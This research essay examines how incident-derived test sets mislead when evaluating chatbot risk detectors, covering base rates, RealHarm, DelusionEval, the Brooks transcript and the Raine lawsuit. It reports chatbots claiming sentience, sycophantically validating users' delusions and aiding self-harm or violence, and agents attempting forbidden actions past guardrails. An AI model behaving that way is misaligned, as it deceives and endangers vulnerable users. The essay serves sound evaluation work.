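# Hindsight and outcome selection bias in safety evaluations built from incidents

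## How a test set built from incidents can mislead

An incident-derived evaluation is a test set built from cases already known to have gone wrong. Medicine and aviation use similar tests. In AI chatbot safety research, the cases are mostly conversations that came before a suicide, an attack or a mental breakdown. Developers and researchers run a safety system over the transcripts and count how many it flags. This is reasonable, but the results are easy to misread because whoever prepared the test knew how each conversation ended, and similar conversations that ended harmlessly are usually left out.

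### Why developers test detectors on incidents

The system under test is often a conversation-level risk detector, which reads one or more whole conversations by the same user and flags signs of serious harm to come. A filter that reads one message at a time can miss such signs. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, which may be in a separate conversation. OpenAI has a model write short factual notes on such earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses these notes for a limited time if a serious concern comes up.

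The consequences of a flag vary widely, and a wrong one may harm a user who posed no danger. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flagged account or conversation in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or, if they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, notify the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature through which the company may alert a friend or relative the user has nominated. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

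Incidents are an obvious source of test material. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists preventing repeats of past harms and evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes using the reports to find root causes. Many incidents are already on record, with more than 1,200 in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025).

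A small test set from 2025 shows how the method works. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, thought that hazard lists drawn from regulations and theory might miss the failures that really happen. They reviewed over 700 incidents, kept 68 conversations with credible documentation, and asked how many of these incidents existing moderation systems would have prevented. They ran ten such systems, plus three general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The scores ranged from 7 of the 68 conversations, for a commercial filter called Perspective, to 61 for GPT-4o. (Most of the incidents embarrassed a company rather than injuring anyone, and many of the filters read single messages, so this is a cousin of the problem at hand and not the thing itself.)

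A result like this can show that a known failure would now raise a flag. Programmers run a similar test when they keep an input that once crashed a program and rerun it after every change. A detector that misses a notorious transcript plainly has a gap, but passing the test is less informative. Calling the failure "prevented" also claims more than the test shows, because someone still has to act on the flag in time and effectively. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their 68 examples as a quantitative benchmark.

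### The terms and the arithmetic

Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even though the information available at the time would have been the same had it turned out well. Suppose a staff member reads an ambiguous conversation that was flagged and dismisses the flag, and the user later attacks someone. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the attack was predictable from the text, while a reviewer with outcome bias might concede that it wasn't and still judge the dismissal careless.

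Outcome selection means choosing cases for a test set by how they ended. It would distort the results even if the readers were unbiased and the labels were perfect.

The remaining terms are rates. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Out of N conversations, pN are harmful and the detector flags s·pN of them; (1−p)N are harmless and it flags f·(1−p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

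precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each describe the detector's behaviour on one kind of case. Precision also depends on how common the harm is, and whoever assembles the test set decides how common it is there.

In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, 100 precede serious harm. A detector flags 90 of the 100, and 1% of the rest. A developer tests it on the 100 incidents plus 100 harmless conversations picked at random. It flags 90 incidents and, on average, one harmless conversation, so its precision is 90/91, or about 99%. When the same detector runs on all 10 million conversations, it flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is 99,999 false flags. Its precision is then 90/100,089, or about 0.09%, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is right. The table gives its precision at some base rates in between, with the same 90% sensitivity and 1%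 false-positive rate.

| Harmful cases | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 50% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (in use) | 0.001% | 0.09% |

A conversation this detector flags is about 90 times as likely to precede harm as a random one. If the only response to a flag is to give the user the number of a crisis line, sending 100,000 needless messages may be acceptable for the sake of 90 useful ones. But the flags would be wrong far too often to justify calling the police.

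The developer also could not have learned the false-positive rate from 100 harmless conversations. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that the detector flags none of them and its measured precision is 100%. The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million for half of its flags to be right in use. The rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on a rate at 3/n when n trials produce no event, so showing a rate that low would take about 330,000 harmless conversations without a false flag.

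Real measurements fit the formula. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a mental-health chatbot whose company employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly sampled conversations without seeing the automated verdicts and found talk of suicide or self-injury in six. A language model judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. That rate is slightly better than in the invented example, but precision was still only 54.5%. With only six cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The clinicians were looking for risky content, which appeared in 1% of conversations, not for later harm. With the same error rates and a target found in one conversation in 100,000, precision would be about 0.12%.

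The target's rarity depends heavily on how it is defined. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Far fewer of those users go on to die by suicide. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

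Precision can also fall because the language in real conversations differs from that in test conversations. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight worrying chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions. Their simplest detector had an average precision of 76% on held-out test data and 38% on real conversations with the companion app Replika. The Replika figure covers only the six behaviours with enough examples to compare, and it has wide margins of error. Some of the drop may come from the behaviours being rarer in real conversations, and some from unfamiliar language, since Replika users role-play a lot and the training data excluded role-play. Precision fell less, from 86% to 76%, for a detector that sent each candidate to a language model for confirmation.

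### Five errors that make detection look too easy

The most damaging omission is harmless conversations, because false positives can't be counted without them. On a set made only of incidents, a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Le Jeune and colleagues created the safe half of their set by rewriting the chatbot's side of the same 68 incidents, so it contains no ordinary traffic. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and none of the safe ones, which gives it a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 12%. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5 of the 68 safe conversations, or 7%. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce around 735,000 false flags. The rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, since the rewritten conversations keep the users' provocations and most real chats have none, but this set can't be used to check.

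The false-positive rates in the *RealHarm* results are easy to misread because they are false alarms divided by all flags (one minus precision), not by all safe conversations. The reported rate for LLM Guard, one of the ten moderation systems, is 40%, but dividing its 35 false alarms by the 68 safe conversations gives 51%.

Reviewers introduce a different error when they know how a case ended and label ambiguous messages as warnings. Suppose a user writes on Wednesday that she won't need her car after Friday. A reviewer who knows she died that weekend reads this as a farewell, but she could have written the same thing because she had ordered a new car. In a set where every case ended badly, hindsight affects judgments about which message should have raised the alarm, how early, and whether a sensible person would have noticed. It doesn't affect the label on the whole conversation, which is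 just the outcome. A detector that flags the message about the car then gets credit for spotting a warning on Wednesday, even though the same message from a thousand other users would have meant nothing.

Experiments have measured this bias by having people judge the same case with and without knowing its outcome. Some researchers already take steps to avoid it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people rate chatbot answers, the analysts scored the answers before looking at the evaluators' feedback, and gave hindsight bias as the reason.

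Incidents that become known tend to have explicit records, and quiet cases never enter the test set. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so over-represents incidents that grab attention. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues could only use incidents where the exact conversation, or a large part of it, had become public. Companies may also not have been looking for some kinds of harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation while the disturbing conversations were going on, and were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

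Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give some idea of how thin the public record is. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries, only six of which concerned individual people. Their rough estimate for the number of such conversations in the United States that year is 4 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate counts bad replies, most of which presumably led to no tragedy. It also applies OpenAI's own percentages to the whole industry. Still, 12 entries cannot represent the range of ways people in danger talk to a chatbot, and those who say little are the most likely to be missing.

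A test set built from incidents could greatly overstate a detector's sensitivity. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful cases in which people state their plans and 30% of those in which they only hint, and half of all harmful cases involve only hints. Its true sensitivity is 60%. A test set drawn from court filings and news stories might contain only stated plans, in which case the measured sensitivity would be 90%.

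Timing also inflates the score, because a finished transcript includes messages sent too late to act on. If a user announces a suicide in the last message and the detector flags the conversation because of that message, the test records a success. In principle, evaluators can fix this by hiding everything after a cut-off point from both the detector and the reviewer, but the choice of cut-off can change the result a great deal. If 40 of the 90 incidents caught in the worked example were caught only through their final messages, sensitivity is 50% at any cut-off early enough to be useful. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a real gap of this kind. Its safety system agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but its sensitivity was lower when scored turn byturn, largely because the system and the annotators placed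 the first sign of risk at different points. Some earlier studies had scored only finished transcripts, where such a difference cannot show up.

Finally, developers may choose the warning signs from the same cases on which they then test them. Suppose a researcher reads five transcripts that ended in violence and looks for what they share. A trait that is unrelated to violence and that half of all users have, such as chatting after midnight, has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five. If the researcher considers a hundred such traits, on average about three will fit every case. A detector built on those three would score 100% on the five transcripts and do no better than chance on the next five.

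*RealHarm* has a mild form of this problem. Le Jeune and colleagues derived ten hazard categories from their incidents and gave the category descriptions to the general-purpose models as instructions. Those models flagged 61, 60 and 51 of the 68 incidents. Of the other systems, only LLM Guard, which raised many false alarms, flagged more than 51. Le Jeune and colleagues take this as a sign that current models can recognise problematic content if properly instructed. They may well be right, but the models' instructions were based on the same incidents used to test them, while the commercial filters used their vendors' own categories. The experiment therefore can't separate the models' ability from the сadvantage those instructions gave them. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their definitions before they developed any detector, and by keeping related examples together when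 they divided the data for training and testing.

### The error that runs the other way

Incidents are often the cases that earlier safeguards missed. The cases those safeguards stopped never became incidents, so a test on incidents can also understate how much a detector catches.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations a year are heading towards serious harm, and the detector in use flags 900 of them early enough for someone to prevent it. The other 100 become the incidents that make up the test set. When the same detector is run on those 100 transcripts, it flags none, so its measured sensitivity is 0% even though its true sensitivity is 90%. Now suppose a new detector catches 95% of the 900 and 60 of the 100 incidents. It catches 915 of the 1,000, only 15 more than the old one, but measured sensitivity rises from 0% to 60%.

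Counting only realised harm misses the attempts that safeguards block. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this gap for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software. In one condition, agents running on Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% for forbidden actions. External guardrails blocked half of the attempts, so the rate of forbidden actions that took effect was 41%. An evaluator who counted only those actions would have missed half of the attempts. OpenAI deliberately skews its own tests in a related way by selecting examples that are likely to draw a bad response, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

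How much a set of chatbot incidents understates a detector's performance depends on which safeguards were in place when the incidents happened. If nobody was checking conversations for distress, few cases can have been caught and so left out of the record, and the understatement should be small. It should grow as detectors spread, because more of each year's incidents will be ones that the previous year's detectors missed. If two versions of a detector are tested on incidents from different years, the later version may score lower only because its test set has fewer easy cases.

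The obvious fix is to log near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this and cites aviation's confidential reporting system as the mature example. Near misses are harder to identify in conversations. A pilot who reports a near collision can usually say what nearly happened, but when a detector flags a despairing user, a reviewer sends help and the user lives, the log looks the same as it would for a false positive.

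## Chat logs from people who reported delusions

Some people have come to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that it is conscious or that together they have made a discovery that overturns physics. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers have since reused the logs to compare chatbots and test detectors. Each step involved some selection, and the effects of that selection are unusually easy to trace.

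### The logs and the labels

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues surveyed volunteers about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. One of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

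This is outcome selection, which suits a study of what goes wrong. It also favours people who have recognised the harm, or whose families have, because someone who still believes the chatbot is a god has little reason to answer a survey about chatbots causing harm.

Moore and colleagues excluded logs in languages other than English, logs they could not parse, and logs that did not appear to show evidence of delusions. They excluded the last group because they were studying what happens in a delusional spiral, but this also removed anyone who reported harm and whose messages looked ordinary. Including those people would probably have lowered a detector's measured sensitivity. The collection is also uneven, with two people accounting for 48% of the messages and five contributing a single conversation each.

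The team labelled the messages with 28 codes. Each code describes one thing a user or a chatbot may do, such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to have feelings. They began with 53 codes drawn from the logs and from clinical descriptions of delusions, and refined them over three rounds by studying where people and a language model disagreed. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the whole collection, with three earlier messages as context for each message.

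To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's label. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.613. The model's agreement with their majority was 0.566. Agreement was much lower for some codes, down to 0.08 for whether a chatbot misrepresents its abilities.

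Over all 560 messages in this check, 61% of the model's positive labels were right. Among the 280 random messages, only 39% were right, because the behaviours were rarer there. Even the random messages came from people in delusional spirals. If the behaviours were a tenth as common in ordinary chats and the model made errors at the same rates, about one positive label in 18 would be right. This estimate is rough because the random messages included only 25 true examples. Two of the researchers also read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones.

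Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened to these participants and do not distinguish delusional logs from others, because several of the behaviours also occur in harmless chats. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person and saw it misrepresent its sentience or abilities, but this does not establish either behaviour as a reliable warning sign. The study excluded logs without delusions, which guaranteed part of the result, and it had no contented users for comparison, so it cannot show how many of them also treat a chatbot as a person. Moore and colleagues suggest using their labelling tool to flag worrying conversations for human review, but concede that avoiding many false positives remains a challenge.

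### From logs to a test of chatbots

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from the logs of 18 of these people. They designed it to test how chatbots behave, not to test detectors. Researchers use its 589 conversation histories to see how a given model would have replied at each point. It contains no histories from people who came to no harm, so it can't supply a false-positive rate for predicting harm.

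The researchers cut the conversations into overlapping windows of 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they ranked the windows by the share of messages labelled with that behaviour and kept the top tenth, or more when the behaviour was rare. A language model then scored these windows, favouring those that made sense without the earlier conversation, kept to one topic and showed the behaviour clearly. Eight team members read the highest-scoring windows and kept up to 50 per behaviour, checking that each one showed it.

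The researchers test a model by giving it the original transcript up to one of the user's messages and having it write the next reply. They then repeat this with the original transcript up to the user's next message, so the model's own replies never affect later turns. GPT-5.1 judges each reply.

These choices make sense for comparing chatbots, since a window in which no model would misbehave doesn't help tell them apart. But the same choices would make a test of a conversation-level risk detector too easy, because they tend to discard windows in which the warning depends on something said much earlier.

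The figures in the two papers can be compared for four behaviours. The first column of the table covers every chatbot message in the logs. The other two columns cover only the windows that the team chose for each behaviour.

| Chatbot behaviour | All chatbot messages | Original replies in chosen windows | GPT-4o rerun on chosen windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
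| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 30.3% | 14.7% |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

Gemini labeled the messages for the first column and GPT-5.1 labeled them for the others, so small differences mean little. But some differences are large, such as claims of sentience, which appeared in about a fifth of messages in the logs and four-fifths in the chosen windows.

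### GPT-4o compared with itself

For the last column of the table, Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same histories. Across the four delusional behaviours, the share of replies showing the behaviour in question fell from 86.2% in the originals to 50.3% in the rerun. Sycophancy fell from 62.2% to 35.5%, and helping with violence or self-harm fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. The rerun used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so later safety training cannot explain the improvement.

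The original replies did not all come from GPT-4o, but this could explain at most a small part of the gap. In the chosen windows, 64% came from GPT-4o, 26% from models that the team could not identify, and most of the rest from versions of GPT-5. If the mix was the same in the windows chosen for delusional behaviour, GPT-4o's own original rate was at least 78%, even assuming that every reply from another model was delusional.

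Moore and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. They expected one because they had picked harmful conversations on purpose. The rerun also lacked some conditions of the original chats, such as ChatGPT's hidden instructions, its memory of other conversations, and perhaps the exact version of GPT-4o.

Statisticians call this effect of selection regression to the mean. When someone picks cases because a measurement was unusually high, and the measurement is partly luck, a second measurement tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has changed. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same message sensibly once and wildly the next time. If a chatbot has a 50% chance of endorsing a delusion in each of the ten replies in a window, about 5% of windows will contain eight or more bad replies by luck alone. A researcher who keeps only those windows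 will find that about 82% of the replies are bad, and a rerun will bring the rate back to about 50%.

Chance explains only part of why the chosen windows have a higher rate of bad replies than the whole logs. Some users and topics consistently draw worse replies, and the rerun keeps the original messages in the prompt, including the chatbot's earlier bad replies. These effects should persist in the rerun, so regression to the mean predicts a rerun rate between the rate in the whole logs and the rate in the chosen windows.

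If selection explains most of the difference between 86.2% and 50.3%, luck inflated the higher figure, and the lower one is a fair estimate of how GPT-4o behaves in these situations. If the difference comes mostly from the memory and instructions missing from the test, the test understates what users faced, a possibility Moore and colleagues warn about.

They also found that adding 100 earlier messages to GPT-5.4's prompt raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, so missing context does matter. If GPT-4o responded in the same way, closing a gap of 36 points would take about 900 extra messages. That is possible, since ten of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages, but missing context seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the table, three of the four behaviours landed where regression to the mean predicts. The fourth, restating what the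 user said, fell below its rate in the whole logs. Selection alone should not cause that, so either the change of judge or the missing conditions must have played a part.

The team also chose windows in which the chatbot discouraged violence or self-harm, which provides another check on the two explanations. Regression to the mean should make those replies rarer in a rerun, while removing a long, entangled history should make them more common, as it did for GPT-5.4. The share of replies discouraging violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, which favours selection, but the share discouraging self-harm changed little, from 28.0% to 30.0%. This evidence is thin because the violence windows came from only four people and the self-harm windows from six. On balance, both explanations are probably right, and selection looks like the larger effect.

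Moore and colleagues could settle this by rerunning GPT-4o on windows picked at random from the same logs. Random selection would remove regression to the mean, so any remaining gap would have to come from the conditions or the model version. They could also restore the conditions one at a time, such as by adding the user's saved memories to the prompt, and see whether the rate rises.

Comparing a new model with the original transcripts overstates the improvement. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, about 71 points below the originals, but GPT-4o's rerun was also 36 points below its own original replies. The fair comparison is between the two reruns, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, which is still a large improvement. A company that replays its worst incidents through an updated chatbot and reports how many now go well could overstate its progress in the same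 way, unless it also replays them through the old chatbot.

### Flag rates with nothing to compare them to

Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors for worrying chatbot behaviour on 6,237 replies from *DelusionEval*. The cascade, a version in which a language model confirms each candidate, flagged 14.9% of the *DelusionEval* replies. It flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chats often used to represent ordinary traffic.

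A flag rate mixes true flags with false ones, so the difference between the two sets does not establish that the detector can tell dangerous conversations from normal ones. The rate equals s·p + f·(1−p), where s is the detector's sensitivity, f is its false-positive rate and p is the base rate of the behaviours. None of these is known for either set. A perfect detector would give these results if the behaviours occurred in 14.9% of the *DelusionEval* replies and 1.5% of the WildChat replies. A detector that misses 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 1.5% of everything else would give the same results if the behaviours occurred in 47% of the *DelusionEval* replies and none of the WildChat replies, in which case every WildChat flag would be false.

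The two sets also differ in their users, models and conversation lengths. WildChat's users accepted free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its creators filtered out toxic material. Its conversations average between two and three chatbot replies, while the *DelusionEval* windows average about nine and come from conversations that sometimes ran to thousands of messages, mostly with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues also chose many of the windows because the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Claiming consciousness is one of the eight behaviours the detectors flag, so a high flag rate was close to guaranteed.

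The size of the gap also depends on the detector. The cascade flagged about ten times as large a share of *DelusionEval* as of WildChat. A language model working alone flagged 21.5% of *DelusionEval* and 0.4% of WildChat, a ratio of over 50. The cascade flagged more of WildChat than the language model did, which is puzzling because the cascade flags a reply only when the language model also flags it. Akpinar and colleagues don't explain this, but part of the reason may be that repeated calls to the model can produce different verdicts.

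Estimating recall (sensitivity) requires knowing how many real cases the detectors missed. To find out, the researchers would have needed people to label a representative sample of replies, including ones with no flag, but they labelled only replies that at least one detector had flagged. They also reviewed every flag in a small public set of 177 replies from the same research and found that 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct, but the number of missed cases in that set is unknown too. For the full release, *DelusionEval* reports flag rates only as descriptions.

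Their most interesting finding for conversation-level detection is that flags cluster. Once a reply had shown one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as average to show it again. They see this as support for adding up flags over a conversation. Adding them up may well be sound, but the way Moore and colleagues chose the windows would produce clustering by itself. Suppose claims of consciousness fill 80% of the replies in 50 windows chosen for them and 5% of the replies in the other 539. Even if the replies within each window were independent of one another, a reply following such a claim would be about 4.4 times as likely as average to contain another. Repeating the analysis on unselected conversations would show how much of the clustering is due to selection. Akpinar and colleagues add that nobody has shown which patterns of flags predict harm to users.

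The same gap affects a well-known analysis of a single transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had made a major mathematical discovery. His conversation was more than a million words long and took 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Brooks later helped Moore and colleagues find participants. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript and ran parts of it through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a few months earlier for studying emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks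 and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers at the time, but thinks they would have flagged the conversation.

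The classifiers would surely have flagged Brooks's conversation, but we don't know how many others they would have flagged. Suppose OpenAI had set an alarm for any long conversation in which at least 80% of the replies showed unwavering agreement. If one ordinary long conversation in 1,000 set it off, a person could reasonably read each one, but if three in ten did, the alarm would be useless for finding users in trouble. GPT-4o was notorious for agreeing with people, and Zeff gives rates only for Brooks.

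*DelusionEval* suggests that this is a serious worry for the milder behaviours. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of its replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour, but it gave positive affirmation in 61.7% in the windows chosen for affirmation. Some of that affirmation is ordinary politeness. In one history, a user announces 30 days of sobriety, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 congratulates them, and the judge scores the reply 10 out of 10 on positive affirmation. A classifier that counts such replies will find many of them in conversations that are helping the user.

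Part of Adler's argument holds even without a false-positive rate. He argues that companies should state which chatbot behaviours they don't want, measure how often they happen and act on the results. Unwavering agreement with a man who thinks he can bring down the internet is a fault in the chatbot whether or not the man comes to harm. OpenAI could have used the classifiers to find that fault in all its users' chats and fix it, without predicting which users were in danger. Adler also recommends nudging people to start fresh chats, and an unnecessary nudge does very little harm.

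### Why researchers use such logs anyway

The best argument for collecting cases by outcome is that random sampling would find very few. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To find 18 such people by random sampling, researchers would need a week of chats from about 26,000 users, and most of the 18 would show only possible signs. The cases in Moore and colleagues' logs also unfolded over months, and few people share that much private conversation without a strong reason.

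Real logs also contain things that are hard to invent. Moore and colleagues found that the conversations were highly individual and grew out of each user's circumstances, and they doubt that simulated tests can generate anything like them. One participant began by writing screenplays with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, and fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters. Another believed that the chatbot was in torment. When this participant brought it articles as evidence against the belief, the chatbot explained them away. The long histories also let Moore and colleagues measure the effect of context. When they added 350 earlier messages to the prompt, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

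Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, because every model faces the same histories. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out one participant each time, and the direction of the result never changed. The comparisons are still somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the researchers chose most of the windows from conversations in which it had misbehaved. A model with different weaknesses might look better on these windows than it should. Any chatbot that does badly on these histories has a problem regardless of how they were selected, because real people wrote the user messages.

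The logs lack a comparison group, and Moore and colleagues asked for something close to one. Their March 2026 paper urged companies to share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities, including uncertain and borderline events, meaning worrying patterns of use that did not lead to any reported harm. Such cases would show which apparent warning signs also appear when things end well. Logs from a user who spends 300 hours on a mathematical theory with a flattering chatbot, then loses interest and goes back to work, would be more useful for testing a detector than logs from another case like Brooks's.

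Borderline cases would also be biased. A company would probably find them with its existing classifiers, so they would over-represent conversations that those classifiers already rate as alarming, and a detector tested only on them would seem to raise more false alarms than it does in general use. Some users with no reported harm will in fact have been harmed. A company also has an interest in what it releases. Santa Clara University quotes a post in which Adler warned that AI companies tend to share information suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts". Moore and colleagues therefore asked companies to commit to publishing the results of their safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

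## Chat logs read after a suicide and a mass shooting

Adler concluded from Allan Brooks's chats that OpenAI's own tools would have caught the problem. Bereaved families have made a similar argument in court about two other ChatGPT users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

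OpenAI confirms that its automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar months before anyone died, and the same is alleged for Raine. A test that measured only whether a detector would have flagged these two users would count both cases as successes. The families object to what OpenAI did with the flags. Judging that response fairly requires knowing how many other users set off the same flags and never came to harm or hurt anyone.

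### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their complaint. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

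If these figures are right, Adam was easy to find. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag was evidently low, and a low threshold flags many harmless messages. But a threshold of 90% would still have left 23 flags, a little over one a week if they all came between December and April.

The rise in flags is harder to interpret. The parents also allege that by March Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and someone who writes more messages will collect more flags even if the messages are no darker. A detector that looks for escalation would have to account for the number of messages.

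The parents' lawyers fault the system for assessing each item separately. They allege that the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of context. In their *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, they argue that analysing whole conversations "would have revealed textbook warning signs", including growing isolation and farewell behaviours. Hindsight may have helped them pick those two signs, since many teenagers withdraw from their families for a while, and a remark can look like a farewell mainly to someone who knows that it was one. But according to the complaint, Adam also told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, which are recognisable as an emergency without knowing that he later died.

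It matters when the scores were produced. The lawyers present them as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected in real time. If they are, hindsight did not affect them. But outsiders can also run OpenAI's moderation filter on any text, as Le Jeune and colleagues did, so someone could get similar scores by running it on the transcript after a death. Those scores would show what the filter can flag, but not what OpenAI knew in the spring of 2025.

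The *First Amended Complaint* also cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the filter detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy means little when the target is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

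### How many users show similar signs

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this comes to about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

Very few of these users die by suicide in any given week. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Even if all of them had written explicitly to ChatGPT about suicide in their last week, they would be only about one in 870 of the users who showed such signs. Predicting suicide from health records is difficult for the same reason.

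Someone who writes about wanting to die needs help even if they would have survived without it, so the arithmetic doesn't excuse ignoring the 1.2 million. It is an argument only against intrusive responses, such as having a stranger read the chats or telling the parents.

The 0.15% is also too broad a group to compare Adam with, because it includes people who showed such signs once. Far fewer users must have collected more than 20 flags in a week and described several attempts. OpenAI could count them, and what it could reasonably have done depends heavily on the number. Trained staff could read all the chats of 500 such users a week, but if there were 200,000, most would have to get an automated response.

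In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). So each side went through the same log after the death and counted the messages that helped its case. The referrals may help OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT encouraged him, but they weaken any claim that the danger was hard to see, because ChatGPT probably would not have kept sending him for help if nothing in his messages had called for it.

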